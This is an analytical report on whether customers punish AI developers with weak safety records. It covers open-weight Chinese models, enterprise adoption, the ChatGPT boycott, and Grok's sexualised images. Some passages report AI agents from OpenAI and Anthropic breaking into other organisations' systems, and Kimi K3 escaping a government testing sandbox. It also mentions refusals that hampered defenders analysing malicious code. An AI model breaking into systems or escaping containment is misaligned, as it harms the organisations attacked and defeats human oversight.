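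Spending is the most relevant measure for reputational pressure, because a developer can only lose revenue that it has. The open-weight developers have little revenue to lose from their current Western customers and a large market still to win. But these sources contain little data on customers inside China, where the claim that buyers leave safety to the state would matter most.

### Trials at large companies

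Large companies have been slower to adopt open-weight models than the token counts suggest. Kulp (2026) spoke to technology executives in August for *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* and found several still experimenting. Scott Likens of PwC, a consulting firm, said that open-weight models were among his clients' top three topics but that he did not see them in use "at scale". SmartBear, a software company, was still working out whether sending some requests to an open model would save money. Smartsheet, which sells work-management software, relied mostly on models from Anthropic and Amazon.

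Harman Kaur, the chief technology officer of the security company Tanium, described a hesitation that came close to reputational pressure. She said that Chinese open models tended to perform better, but that she did not know whether Tanium should provide them to its customers. A supplier can therefore lose a sale because of its origin even when its product is good. SmartBear's Fitz Nowlan was less worried because he thought political bias in a Chinese model would hardly affect technical work such as choosing which software tool to call.

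Some of the most interested buyers are companies one would expect to be especially careful. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, told Kulp that open models appeal to businesses in heavily regulated industries, such as finance and healthcare, that want to keep data on their own machines, and to businesses that have finished experimenting with AI and want to cut the cost of running it on a large scale. For the regulated companies, concern about one kind of safety, data protection, is a reason to choose an open-weight model, and it may lead them to a developer that does poorly on catastrophic-risk safety.

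Established suppliers still dominate in large companies, according to *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of chief information officers by the investor Andreessen Horowitz. Of the companies surveyed, 78% used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. Many large companies already bought from several developers, and they can add a cheap Chinese model to the ones they use.

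### Named companies and their reasons

Several companies have said publicly that they divide their work this way. LiFO's *Οι εταιρείες στρέφονται στην Κίνα για φτηνότερη τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of Financial Times reporting, gives four examples.

- DoorDash, a food-delivery company, gives simpler tasks to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and keeps Anthropic's Fable for the hardest ones.
- Siemens, the German engineering group, uses DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral alongside American laboratories because it wants flexibility.
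- Airbnb uses a limited number of Chinese models, and only through approved hosts in the United States, to protect its data.
- Lindy, a San Francisco start-up, has moved from Anthropic to DeepSeek.

Only Lindy fits the description of a customer that has left careful developers for a low-rated one. Siemens fits the segmentation claim least well, because it buys from high-rated developers and also uses models from three of the six low-rated ones. DoorDash also divides its work between high-rated developers and Moonshot, which the institute has not graded.

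Revolut, a British digital bank, began running Z.ai's GLM model for about 2,000 engineers in April 2026, and has cited cost as a reason. David Abitbol, who runs the bank's AI infrastructure, says the bill is now a tenth of what Revolut used to pay Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CzechCrunch's *Revolut vyměnil Claude za čínské modely*. Some engineers had been spending $1,000 to $10,000 a month on an AI assistant without a clear return.

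The saving is probably smaller than that. The comparison reportedly leaves out cloud services, staff and monitoring, and Abitbol did not say whether Revolut rents or owns its 56 Nvidia chips, which would cost about $2 million to buy. Revolut also reports that engineers now spend 60% less time writing code. But it had strictly limited their budget for Claude, while their use of GLM is unlimited, so the improvement doesn't show that GLM is the better model.

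According to Abitbol, Revolut still uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but only as the exception, and it sends work with images to other models because GLM handles only text. TechRadar's *We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI* instead says that Revolut cut Claude out entirely.

He also acknowledges a "stigma" around Chinese models, but says Revolut downloads the weights and runs them in the United States, so no data goes to China. Its agents can run only approved commands inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer system, and a person always oversees the work. These precautions show some concern for safety, specifically the bank's own and its customers'.

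Fear of losing access to a supplier is another reason to switch. In June 2026 the American government suspended access to Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un'AI cinese installata in casa* points out that nobody can switch off a model whose weights are on a company's own servers. A European bank may therefore feel safer with an open-weight model from a low-rated developer than with a closed model from a high-rated one.

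### Whether customers or tasks divide the market

The wider data mostly supports the idea that buyers divide their work among models by difficulty and price. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, one AI investor predicts that open models will eventually handle 95% of business queries and that the other 5% may go to OpenAI or Anthropic. On Vercel's service, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of coding tokens in July, while Anthropic received more than 80% of coding spending. Vercel concludes that buyers first decide what kind of model a task requires, then choose among models of that kind by price.

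Totals like these can't prove that the same companies are doing both. Some companies could be using DeepSeek for all their code while others use only Claude. The best evidence for this comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which studied sales through OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud. In any given month, more than half of firms used a single model. Most of the others sent over 90% of their work to one model, which suggests that they were trying out alternatives rather than routinely dividing tasks between models.

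Those figures stop in 2025, and they count each firm equally, regardless of size. The share of firms that used several models had already doubled in two years, from about 25% to 50%. Large users also behave differently from small ones. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume workloads use more than 30 models on average. If 90 small firms each use one model, and ten large firms each use several models and a hundred times as many tokens as a small firm, then 90% of firms use a single model, but the other 10% account for 92% of the tokens. Both findings can therefore be true, and dividing work among models by task probably matters more among the customers with the most money to withdraw.

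Price alone does not explain which models buyers choose. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, yet accounted for less than 30% of OpenRouter's tokens throughout 2025. Safety concerns could be part of the reason. But when Z.ai and Moonshot released more capable models in June and July 2026, the open-weight share of Vercel's spending more than doubled in a month, which better capability explains more plausibly than a sudden improvement in safety practices.

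If companies divide their tasks among developers, many of the business customers of low-rated developers do care about safety. Those developers may still face little pressure, because a concerned company can often satisfy itself by keeping the cheap model away from risky work. Suppose all of a developer's customers care about safety, but each withdraws only its most sensitive tasks, which make up 5% of its spending with that developer. The developer loses 5% of its revenue, the same as if 95% of its customers were indifferent and the other 5% left altogether.

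After a scandal, indifferent customers would stay, but a company that already uses Claude for difficult work could move its routine work there too, at a higher price. On Vercel's service, switching requires changing one line of code. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five shifted at least a quarter of their work between models.

Menlo's earlier finding that only 11% of companies switched suppliers in a year therefore understates how easily some buyers can switch. However, most of these buyers evidently switch for price or performance, and Vercel's count includes switches between two models from the same developer.

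Tunguz (2025), a venture investor, reports from OpenRouter's data that most models lose 60% to 70% of their users within a month. DeepSeek R1 kept 25% to 35% of its users into the next month, compared with 40% to 50% for Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from high-rated OpenAI, had no better retention than R1. R1's users look more like people trying out inexpensive models than a group loyal to low-rated developers.

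### What a boycott can withhold

A customer who stops using an open-weight model may not reduce its developer's revenue, because customers often buy access from a host instead of the developer. Demirer and colleagues describe how customers may also reach hosts through a marketplace such as OpenRouter. OpenRouter listed 27 hosts in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, and more than 20 of them carried some of the same models.

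A lost sale costs the developer money only if the host pays it a fee. When Revolut runs GLM itself, it may pay Z.ai nothing.

Thomson Reuters has built a document-review model on Alibaba's Qwen, and it does work that used to run on Claude. Harvey, a legal technology company that OpenAI has funded, trained its own model from Moonshot's Kimi K3. The lawyers who use these products may not know that Alibaba or Moonshot was involved.

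Distributors can still object to a model for their own reasons. The French finance ministry disconnected Qwen after suspicions of pro-Chinese bias, according to L'Informaticien's *Bercy débranche Qwen AI après des soupçons de biais prochinois*. The French state's platform for government departments, however, offered both Qwen and DeepSeek and planned to replace a Qwen coding model with one from DeepSeek at the end of October, according to Mendès France (2026), *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2*. The platform warned users that DeepSeek's answers might be censored but gave no such warning for Qwen. Mistral, which presents itself as a European alternative, also offers Z.ai's GLM. Losing any of these distributors would make a Chinese model less visible but might not reduce its profits.

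Open-weight developers also sell access to their own models, so they have some revenue to lose. Nolan relays a report that DeepSeek took in about $70 million in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $120 million, and its gross profit would be about $54 million at a gross margin of 44.6%. It would lose all of that profit if every customer left, but only $1.6 million a year if a tenth of its revenue came from concerned buyers and 30% of them left, as in the earlier example of the threshold formula. DeepSeek was also trying to raise $7.4 billion, so its investors could withhold far more than its current customers could.

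If hosts paid fees to developers, developers would again lose some revenue when customers left. Moonshot has been asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from hosting Kimi K3, although the talks were at an early stage in August. If the three companies agreed, a customer who stopped spending $1 million a year on the model would cost Moonshot up to $300,000 a year. Nearly all of that would be profit, because the host pays for the computers. Moonshot would also depend on three large American companies, which would give each of them some leverage over its safety practices.

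Free users may also be commercially valuable to a developer. Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese technology industry alliance, told Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, that companies often open their technology early to attract other developers and become more commercial later. Alibaba's Qwen models have had 2 billion downloads, and people have published more than 151,000 modified versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If Alibaba hopes that some of these people will become paying customers, a boycott could reduce its future sales. It is unknown how many would have paid, and a developer that needs money will not give much weight to such distant sales.

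High-rated developers have started to use safety to compete for these customers. In October, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told businesses that were adopting Chinese models to consider "safety and security elements" and recommended Western models for cybersecurity. She presumably thinks some buyers care about this. But her argument was about the buyer's own security, and a Chinese expert replied in Global Times that this depends on how a company deploys a model and isolates its data. That reply has some merit for a company that runs the weights itself.

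### Whether deployers can set the safeguards

In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral responded to its failing grade by defending open weights. It said businesses can fine-tune its models and add whatever safety controls their work requires. It also warned against letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone, and called open, independently examined models a check on that power.

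In July 2026, 235 companies made a similar case in a letter organised by Microsoft. They argued that closed models can also fail or be compromised by attackers in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that open weights let many researchers find flaws and develop safeguards (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories include Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, and Amazon, which rents them out. OpenAI signed later. Anthropic did not sign, and published a response that stressed the danger of cyberattacks and biological attacks but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

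The argument about deployers is right for companies that want their systems to be safe. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do. Revolut's sandbox is a safeguard in that surrounding system, and Z.ai could not have built it for the bank.

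Relying on deployers to add safeguards fails for people who want to cause harm, because anyone who downloads the weights becomes a deployer. Someone planning a biological attack will not install a filter against biological weapons, and can remove the one that came with the model. The deployers with the strongest reasons to add safeguards mostly posed little catastrophic risk to begin with.

Openness does help outsiders examine models and defend themselves. Refusals meant to protect the public can also obstruct people who are trying to protect it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hanna Foerster, a researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study offensive hacking also struggle to get special access to closed models.

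*Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) collected more than 4,400 answers to politically sensitive questions from models that European companies offer, and classed 47% of GLM's English answers as propaganda or refusals. Anyone can put the same questions to a closed model, but having the weights allows deeper tests, such as examining the model's internal workings or checking how easily further training removes its refusals. However, if researchers find a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model, the developer can't correct the copies people have already downloaded, whereas the developer of a closed model can change it for every user at once.

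Open weights don't prevent a developer from doing most of what the institute grades, which weakens Mistral's reply. Mistral could test a model for dangerous abilities before release, publish the results and answer the institute's survey. Z.ai also publishes open weights, yet it answered the survey and scored much higher than Mistral on Current Harms. OpenAI, which has a high rating, has released open-weight models too. The business model therefore can't explain all of Mistral's low score.

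Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects to restrictions on more practical grounds. He argues that once capable models are freely available, controls on American developers are unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar abilities. This is a reason to doubt national restrictions, but also to care what Chinese laboratories do before they publish a model, since no one can hold it back afterward. If buyers accept that safety is the deployer's job, they will direct their praise and complaints at the deployer, and the developer will face even less pressure before release, when its choices matter most.

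### Grok and Meta AI

Consumer products from xAI and Meta connect developer and user more directly. Grok seems to attract several kinds of user. Bell (2026), in *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think*, relayed a report in June that sexual and other explicit uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. This fits the small survey in which Grok's users gave its looser content policy as their main reason for choosing it.

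A group's share of traffic can differ widely from its share of users. If a tenth of users each generated twelve times as much traffic as each of the others, they would account for 57% of the total. People who use Grok for explicit material may also care about other risks. Sexual content can cause serious harm, as the scandal over Grok's images of real people showed, but it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

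xAI is also clearly seeking business customers, who are more likely than people looking for explicit images to have a compliance department. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that Grok Bot, an agent that can browse websites and process invoices, had 800,000 paid weekly users in early October 2026, twice as many as in September. She also said business use was growing fastest, in areas such as sales and engineering, according to UA.News' *SpaceX CEO Musk says Grok Bot costs are too high*. These are the company's own figures for a product launched in August, and they don't show how many customers will stay.

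Software developers also use xAI's models. Its Grok Imagine made 31% of the videos on Vercel's service in July and accounted for 16.4% of the spending. In text, xAI briefly had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025, and Demirer and colleagues single out its coding model as a success. By April 2026, xAI's share had fallen to about 1%, so it did not have a group of programmers who would use Grok whatever its rivals offered.

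Meta's position is different because its assistant comes inside apps such as WhatsApp. People chose those apps to talk to friends or because everyone they know uses them, and Meta added the assistant later. A large number of Meta AI users would therefore be weak evidence of what people want from an AI developer, because it would partly reflect how many people use WhatsApp.

A user who dislikes Meta's safety practices can ignore its assistant, but Meta loses no subscription when she does. She would have to give up the app, and with it her contacts, to deprive Meta of the advertising revenue she brings in. Meta may therefore be well protected from customers who care a good deal about safety. To find out whether its users are indifferent to safety, researchers would need to offer them a choice of assistants inside the same app and show them each developer's safety record.

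## Cases in which an AI developer's reputation was damaged

A scandal is a rough substitute for an experiment that shows people a developer's safety record, because users learn something bad about the developer and usage data may show whether they leave. Four episodes between late 2025 and late 2026 allow this check. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon, xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, and security researchers reported problems with two Chinese models. If market segmentation protects low-rated developers, OpenAI and Anthropic should have lost customers, while xAI and the Chinese developers should have kept theirs.

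### The ChatGPT boycott

At the start of 2026, Claude was the only AI model in the American military's classified systems. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said he supported Anthropic's limits, announced his company's own agreement with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the value of OpenAI's agreement at up to $200 million.

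Users reacted the next day. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use, counted 295% more US uninstalls of ChatGPT on Saturday than on Friday. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775%. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, when it reached first place in Apple's US app store. Subscription sales through the Claude app rose 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday, or 60% over the two days, so some of the new users were paying.

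A campaign called QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million supporters. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explains that this number combines people who cancelled a subscription, people who promised to stop using the app and people who only shared news of the boycott. The campaign was openly political, and according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Boycott Threat After Pentagon Deal Sparks Online Backlash*, it said on its website that it wanted chief executives to "think twice before they get in bed with Trump". The campaign also told people to stop using Grok.

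On 2 March, OpenAI announced changes to the contract. The original terms, set out in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The new terms prohibit intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from other companies. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

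Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called OpenAI's revised Pentagon contract a significant improvement on surveillance, but pointed out that it did not address autonomous weapons. Other legal experts doubted that anyone could enforce the restrictions (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled messages that week raised more questions about how far it would go along with the government. OpenAI and the Pentagon had not formally signed the new version by 3 March, according to sources cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

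It is hard to say how much of this change customers caused. Nolan describes objections from users, outside critics and OpenAI's own staff, all within a few days. OpenAI acted before it could have known how many subscribers it would lose, though it could have been responding to a loss it expected. The change was probably also easy to make. OpenAI reported that the Pentagon already shared its commitment to avoiding domestic surveillance. If so, neither side gave up much by writing it into the contract. In the threshold formula, a small expected loss is enough to bring about such a change.

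### What a day-on-day percentage hides

A rise of 295% means that almost four times as many people removed the app as on the day before. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of people. If an app had 100 million users and 100,000 of them removed it on a normal day, a 295% rise would bring that to 395,000, or only about 0.4% of users.

The comparison also depends on a single Friday. Lee's figure for 28 February to 3 March is better, with uninstalls averaging 200% above the previous 30 days, or three times the usual number. At that rate, 1.2 million people in the example would leave in four days instead of 400,000. The extra 800,000 are 0.8% of users.

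Lee also contrasts the 295% with an average daily change of 9% over the previous month. Uninstalls can't have grown by 9% every day, or they would have multiplied by 13 in a month. The average of daily percentage changes can be positive even when there is no overall growth. If uninstalls rise from 100 to 150 and then fall back to 100, the changes are +50% and −33%, which average about +8%.

Daily use is more informative than uninstalls, because someone who deletes the app may keep using ChatGPT in a browser or reinstall it a week later. ChatGPT's US daily users fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but many people use work tools less at weekends, and Lee puts the fall from the previous week at only 2%. Worldwide, daily users rose 3% on Monday.

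The United States and Israel attacked Iran on the same Saturday that the Pentagon agreement was in the news, and SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal* treats the uninstalls as a sign that the war was unpopular. The effects of the agreement and the attack are difficult to separate, because the attack gave people another reason to dislike a company that had just agreed to supply the military.

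In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto (2026) estimated what a large boycott would cost OpenAI. He assumed that 10 million people left, more than he thought actually had, and that 5% of them had been paying. OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions and about $10 million a month. Over a year, that loss would be 0.4% of the $30 billion he gives as the company's 2026 revenue target, and less than the maximum value of the Pentagon contract.

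### Whether the effect lasted

Apptopia, another company that estimates app use, publishes monthly figures that cover a longer period. The table shows three apps' shares of the people in the United States who use a leading chatbot app on a given day. The January figures come from Blacker's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), and the February, March and April figures come from Apptopia's March, April and May briefs, respectively.

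| Month (2026) | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% | 15.2% |
| February | 42% | about 4% | 15.3% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% | 13.5% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% | not published |

ChatGPT's share had been falling since the previous summer, mainly because of Google's Gemini. It fell about three percentage points in February, almost all of it before the agreement, and about three more in March, so the boycott didn't visibly speed up the decline. ChatGPT's downloads rose 8% in March.

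The boycott's effect is much clearer in Claude's figures. Claude's daily users rose 167% in March, and visits to its website rose from 288 million in February to 722 million, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026). The new users did not disappear after the news had passed, and in May Claude had about 17% of the American market.

Some of this growth would have happened anyway. Apptopia attributed Claude's success largely to a better product and to advertising, and noted that the app had been rising since late January. It ranked 124th in Apple's store on 28 January and had made most of the climb to first place by 22 February. But Apptopia made this judgement before the March figures came out. Claude's daily users nearly tripled in one month, a change that Apptopia's head of research later called "a step function, not a trend line". Gradual improvements to the product don't easily explain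 such a sudden increase.

Most people who took up Claude don't seem to have given up ChatGPT. The share of Claude's users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May, according to Blacker (2026), in *Gen AI Chatbots*, whereas it should have fallen if many had switched completely. He concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users. However, Apptopia's later *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. Of the four such pairs of apps it covers, this was the only one in which the older app lost time. ChatGPT's usage may therefore have fallen more than its number of users.

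ChatGPT uninstalls stayed high into April. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Uninstall Rate Up 132% Year Over Year as Competition Bites* cites Sensor Tower figures showing they were 413% above the previous year's level in March and 132% above it in April. Part of both increases is due to ChatGPT having more users than a year earlier.

Such losses are hard to detect in a growing market. Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor quoted in the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026), thinks the boycott drew so much attention to AI assistants that OpenAI's total active users stayed about flat while Anthropic's rose sharply. A flat total can still include a loss, because an app that would have grown 5% in a month without a boycott barely changes in size if the boycott drives away 5% of its users.

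ChatGPT later reached a billion monthly users, faster than any previous app (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). But its market share on 31 May was a record low of 46.4%, according to Sensor Tower (Pearl, *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*, 2026). Its share could fall while its user count rose because rivals were growing faster. By mid-2026, Gemini had 662 million monthly users and Claude had 245 million, according to Sensor Tower figures cited in The American Bazaar.

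OpenAI's customers therefore punished it only lightly, while Anthropic gained a great deal. That gain matters for reputational pressure because some people who chose Claude in March might otherwise have chosen ChatGPT. But Anthropic had publicly refused the same contract at the same time, and users rarely have such an obvious alternative after a safety failure.

### xAI and Google accepted similar terms

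The Pentagon agreements are the closest thing to a direct test of the segmentation claim, because xAI and OpenAI accepted similar terms. On 23 February, four days before OpenAI's deal, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI had signed an agreement for classified work and accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was refusing. If the two developers' customers cared equally about these terms, Grok should have suffered at least as much as ChatGPT.

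The public reaction against xAI was far smaller than the one against OpenAI. OpenAI faced a protest outside its offices, many one-star reviews and QuitGPT, a campaign named after its product, and it amended its contract within days. The campaign mentioned xAI's Grok as a second target. xAI did not answer Axios's questions and appears not to have changed its terms.

The usage data supports the claim less. Apptopia estimates that the chatbot market grew 5% from February to March. Together with the shares in the table, this implies that ChatGPT lost about 3% of its US daily users in March and Grok about 7%. Grok's downloads fell 13% that month. So Grok did worse than ChatGPT, the opposite of what one would expect if only OpenAI's customers cared.

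The March fall in Grok's use doesn't show that the military deal drove users away. Grok had grown quickly in January, when its image tools attracted attention, and the fall may be the end of that boom. The deal was also public for only the last few days of February, so a monthly average can't show how users first responded to it.

The difference in public reaction has several possible explanations besides indifferent customers. One is that ChatGPT had more users. In a survey that ended on the day of the Axios report, 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT and 8% said they used Grok, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). If users of both had been equally willing to leave, Grok would have lost less than a fifth as many. Altman had also endorsed Anthropic's limits before he signed, which made OpenAI look hypocritical.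 Elon Musk had made no such promise, so his critics had learned little new.

Google's experience is further evidence against the simplest version of the claim. In late April it agreed to let the military use Gemini in classified systems. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes the terms as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal and that Google's leadership did not give way. Users don't seem to have minded much, since Gemini's US daily users rose every month through May, according to Blacker.

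Google is a high-rated developer, and its assistant had a quarter of the American market before the deal. If Google could sign such an agreement without a boycott, xAI's customers don't have to be unusual to explain why xAI avoided one too. OpenAI looks like the exception, probably because it replaced Anthropic within hours of the government punishing Anthropic for its refusal. Users may have been reacting more to that sequence of events than to the terms of the agreement.

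### Grok's sexualised images

Late in 2025, users of X found that they could tag Grok and ask it to sexualise photos of real women and children. *Grok Is a Straight Shooter* (Anirban, 2026) summarises the official response, drawing on other news reports. In January, the British communications regulator Ofcom began to investigate X, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation days later. The European Commission began formal proceedings on 26 January. In March, three teenagers sued xAI in California, alleging that Grok had produced explicit images of them.

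Grok grew during the scandal. Its share of US daily users rose from 12% in December to 15.2% in January, its highest yet, Blacker reports. Downloads peaked at 20 million that month, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026). Apptopia's briefs give conflicting accounts of how fast Grok had been growing the previous autumn, so it is hard to say how unusual January was. But the scandal clearly did not cause an immediate loss of users, and it may have advertised the feature to people who wanted it.

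Of the four episodes, this one most clearly supports the segmentation claim. The victims were the people in the photographs, and many of them were not xAI customers, so they had no subscription to cancel. The people who made the images were customers, and they got what they wanted. Catastrophic misuse would divide harm between a developer's users and everyone else in much the same way.

Grok's downloads did fall later, and by May they were less than half of their January peak. Its US daily users fell 28.2% between April and June, and Apptopia found that most of those who left were casual users. The share of Grok's users who also used Claude rose to 11.1% in May, nearly three times the share at the start of the year.

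Some of these people may have left in disgust after a delay, but the timing fits better with the novelty wearing off. People who objected to the images had reason to leave in January, when regulators and newspapers were paying most attention, while those who had come to try the image tools would leave once they got bored or X restricted the tools. Users also responded to product changes. When xAI released Grok 4.6 in August, US downloads rose 16.6% to 1.9 million and daily users increased for the first time since February, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026).

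xAI had little revenue at risk from individual subscribers in any case. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* cites a survey of 260,000 Americans in which only 0.174% paid for Grok, compared with 6% for ChatGPT. That is about 450 people against 15,600.

X eventually limited the feature. It restricted image editing to paying subscribers and now says it blocks edits that put real people in swimwear or underwear where local law forbids this. Tying the block to local law strongly suggests that X was responding to legal risk, since a company that feared its customers' disapproval would have little reason to keep such edits available wherever they were legal. The restriction to subscribers is harder to interpret. It may have helped X identify people who abused the tool, but it also meant that people had to pay for a notorious feature.

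### Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents

The break-ins of summer 2026 damaged the reputations of the two developers with the best grades for safety. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed at the end of the month that its models had also got into other organisations' systems. The journalists Ding and Anderson write that the incidents alarmed researchers and government leaders, who called for stricter safety screening and more secure testing environments. These incidents directly concerned loss of control over an AI system, unlike the Pentagon agreement.

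August was the first full month in which customers could react to both companies' incidents. Apptopia reports that Claude's US daily users fell 7.0% that month, its downloads fell 10.9%, and its market share fell from 16.6% to 14.4%. But daily users were already falling. In August they were 12.4% below their June peak, which implies a fall of about 5.8% in July, nearly all of it before Anthropic's disclosure. The decline therefore became at most slightly steeper in August.

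Daily use of chatbots across the US market also fell in August, by 3.4%, its third monthly fall in a row. This figure excludes Microsoft's Copilot, which was merging with another app. Claude did worse than average, while two low-rated developers gained users. Meta AI overtook Gemini for second place, with 17.7% of daily users, and Grok grew 1.9%.

The figures don't establish that users punished a careful developer for its lapse and moved to careless ones that they held to a lower standard, because Meta can promote its assistant inside apps that people already use, and xAI had just released a new Grok model. Apptopia saw no increase in ChatGPT users trying Grok in August. It saw a small increase among Claude users, but the overlap was still lower than earlier in July.

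Apptopia finds only mixed signs that a general backlash against AI had reached chatbot apps. It cites polls in which 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area and 52% were more concerned than excited about AI. It also cites a CNBC report that Anthropic planned to list public hostility to its product and data centres as a risk in the document it must file before selling shares to the public. Companies list many unlikely risks in such documents, but listing this one suggests that Anthropic's lawyers thought investors should know that public hostility could hurt the business.

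App figures reveal little about whether Anthropic's revenue growth slowed, because most of its revenue comes from businesses. *The Inference Bottleneck* attributes roughly 80% of revenue to business and developer access and 20% to the consumer product. If a 7% fall in app users had reduced consumer revenue by the same proportion, total revenue would have fallen by only 1.4%, which rapid growth elsewhere could easily hide.

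Business customers had more reason than consumers to worry about an agent that attacks other companies' computers, since many of them run such agents on their own systems. But a large customer can't always switch developers quickly. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists what it may have to rebuild, including tools such as Claude Code that already have permissions inside its software, connections to other applications, and tests written around one model's behaviour. A company that decided in August to reduce its reliance on Anthropic or OpenAI might still have been paying its full bill in the autumn. The two developers could therefore have lost future contracts because of the break-ins without any effect on revenue in the months that followed.

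Customers who disapproved also had fewer good alternatives than they did in March. A company that left OpenAI because of the Hugging Face attack could have moved to Anthropic, but Anthropic had reported break-ins of its own. When several leading developers fail in similar ways at about the same time, buyers who care about safety may stay with their current provider, so low switching is weak evidence about their preferences.

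### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek

Moonshot, which has no grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model broke out of a testing environment run by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. Ding and Anderson note that, unlike the American agents, K3 did not try to attack other companies' websites. But researchers said at the time that the test showed K3 lacked cybersecurity controls.

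Downloads of the Kimi app surged briefly after the release. They passed Grok's for one day but stayed well below those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (Blacker 2026, *GenAI Chatbots*). By the end of August they had, in Apptopia's phrase, "dwindled back to irrelevance". Curiosity about a new model often fades that fast, so the decline isn't evidence that the escape put anyone off. These figures exclude businesses that download Kimi's weights or rent them from a host.

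In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek already had few ordinary American users to lose. Apptopia reports that the number using its app each day fell from 179,000 in September 2025 to 114,000 in March 2026, about 1% of the market, so CrowdStrike's report can't have caused that decline.

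There is little evidence from after the report. In the week of 16 November, four Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still received just over half of OpenRouter's text requests, so the use of Chinese models generally had not collapsed. A smaller loss can't be ruled out without a matching figure from September and a separate one for DeepSeek.

A boycott would have been an odd response to either report. Hackers who run the weights themselves pay DeepSeek nothing, and the companies they attacked may never have been its customers. A legitimate business might worry that the same weaknesses would affect its own systems, but it could also reasonably decide that a model's usefulness to hackers was not its concern.

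The Chinese developers Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities. Ding and Anderson connect this change to signals from the Chinese government, including a proposed export ban. They do not mention pressure from customers.

### How the four episodes compare

The evidence differs so much between episodes that a direct ranking would mean little, but the table puts the main points side by side.

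| Episode | Who could withdraw custom | What happened to use | How long the data runs | Who pressed for the changes that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | ChatGPT users and subscribers | Uninstalls tripled for four days; ChatGPT's share continued to fall at its earlier pace, and Claude's rose sharply | Several months | Users, staff and outside critics |
| Grok's images | Grok and X users, though few of the victims | Grok's share rose during the scandal and fell later | About eight months | Mainly regulators, judging by the limits X chose |
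| OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins | Consumers and, more importantly, businesses | Claude's app use fell 7% in August, after a similar fall in July | One month after the disclosures | Researchers and government leaders |
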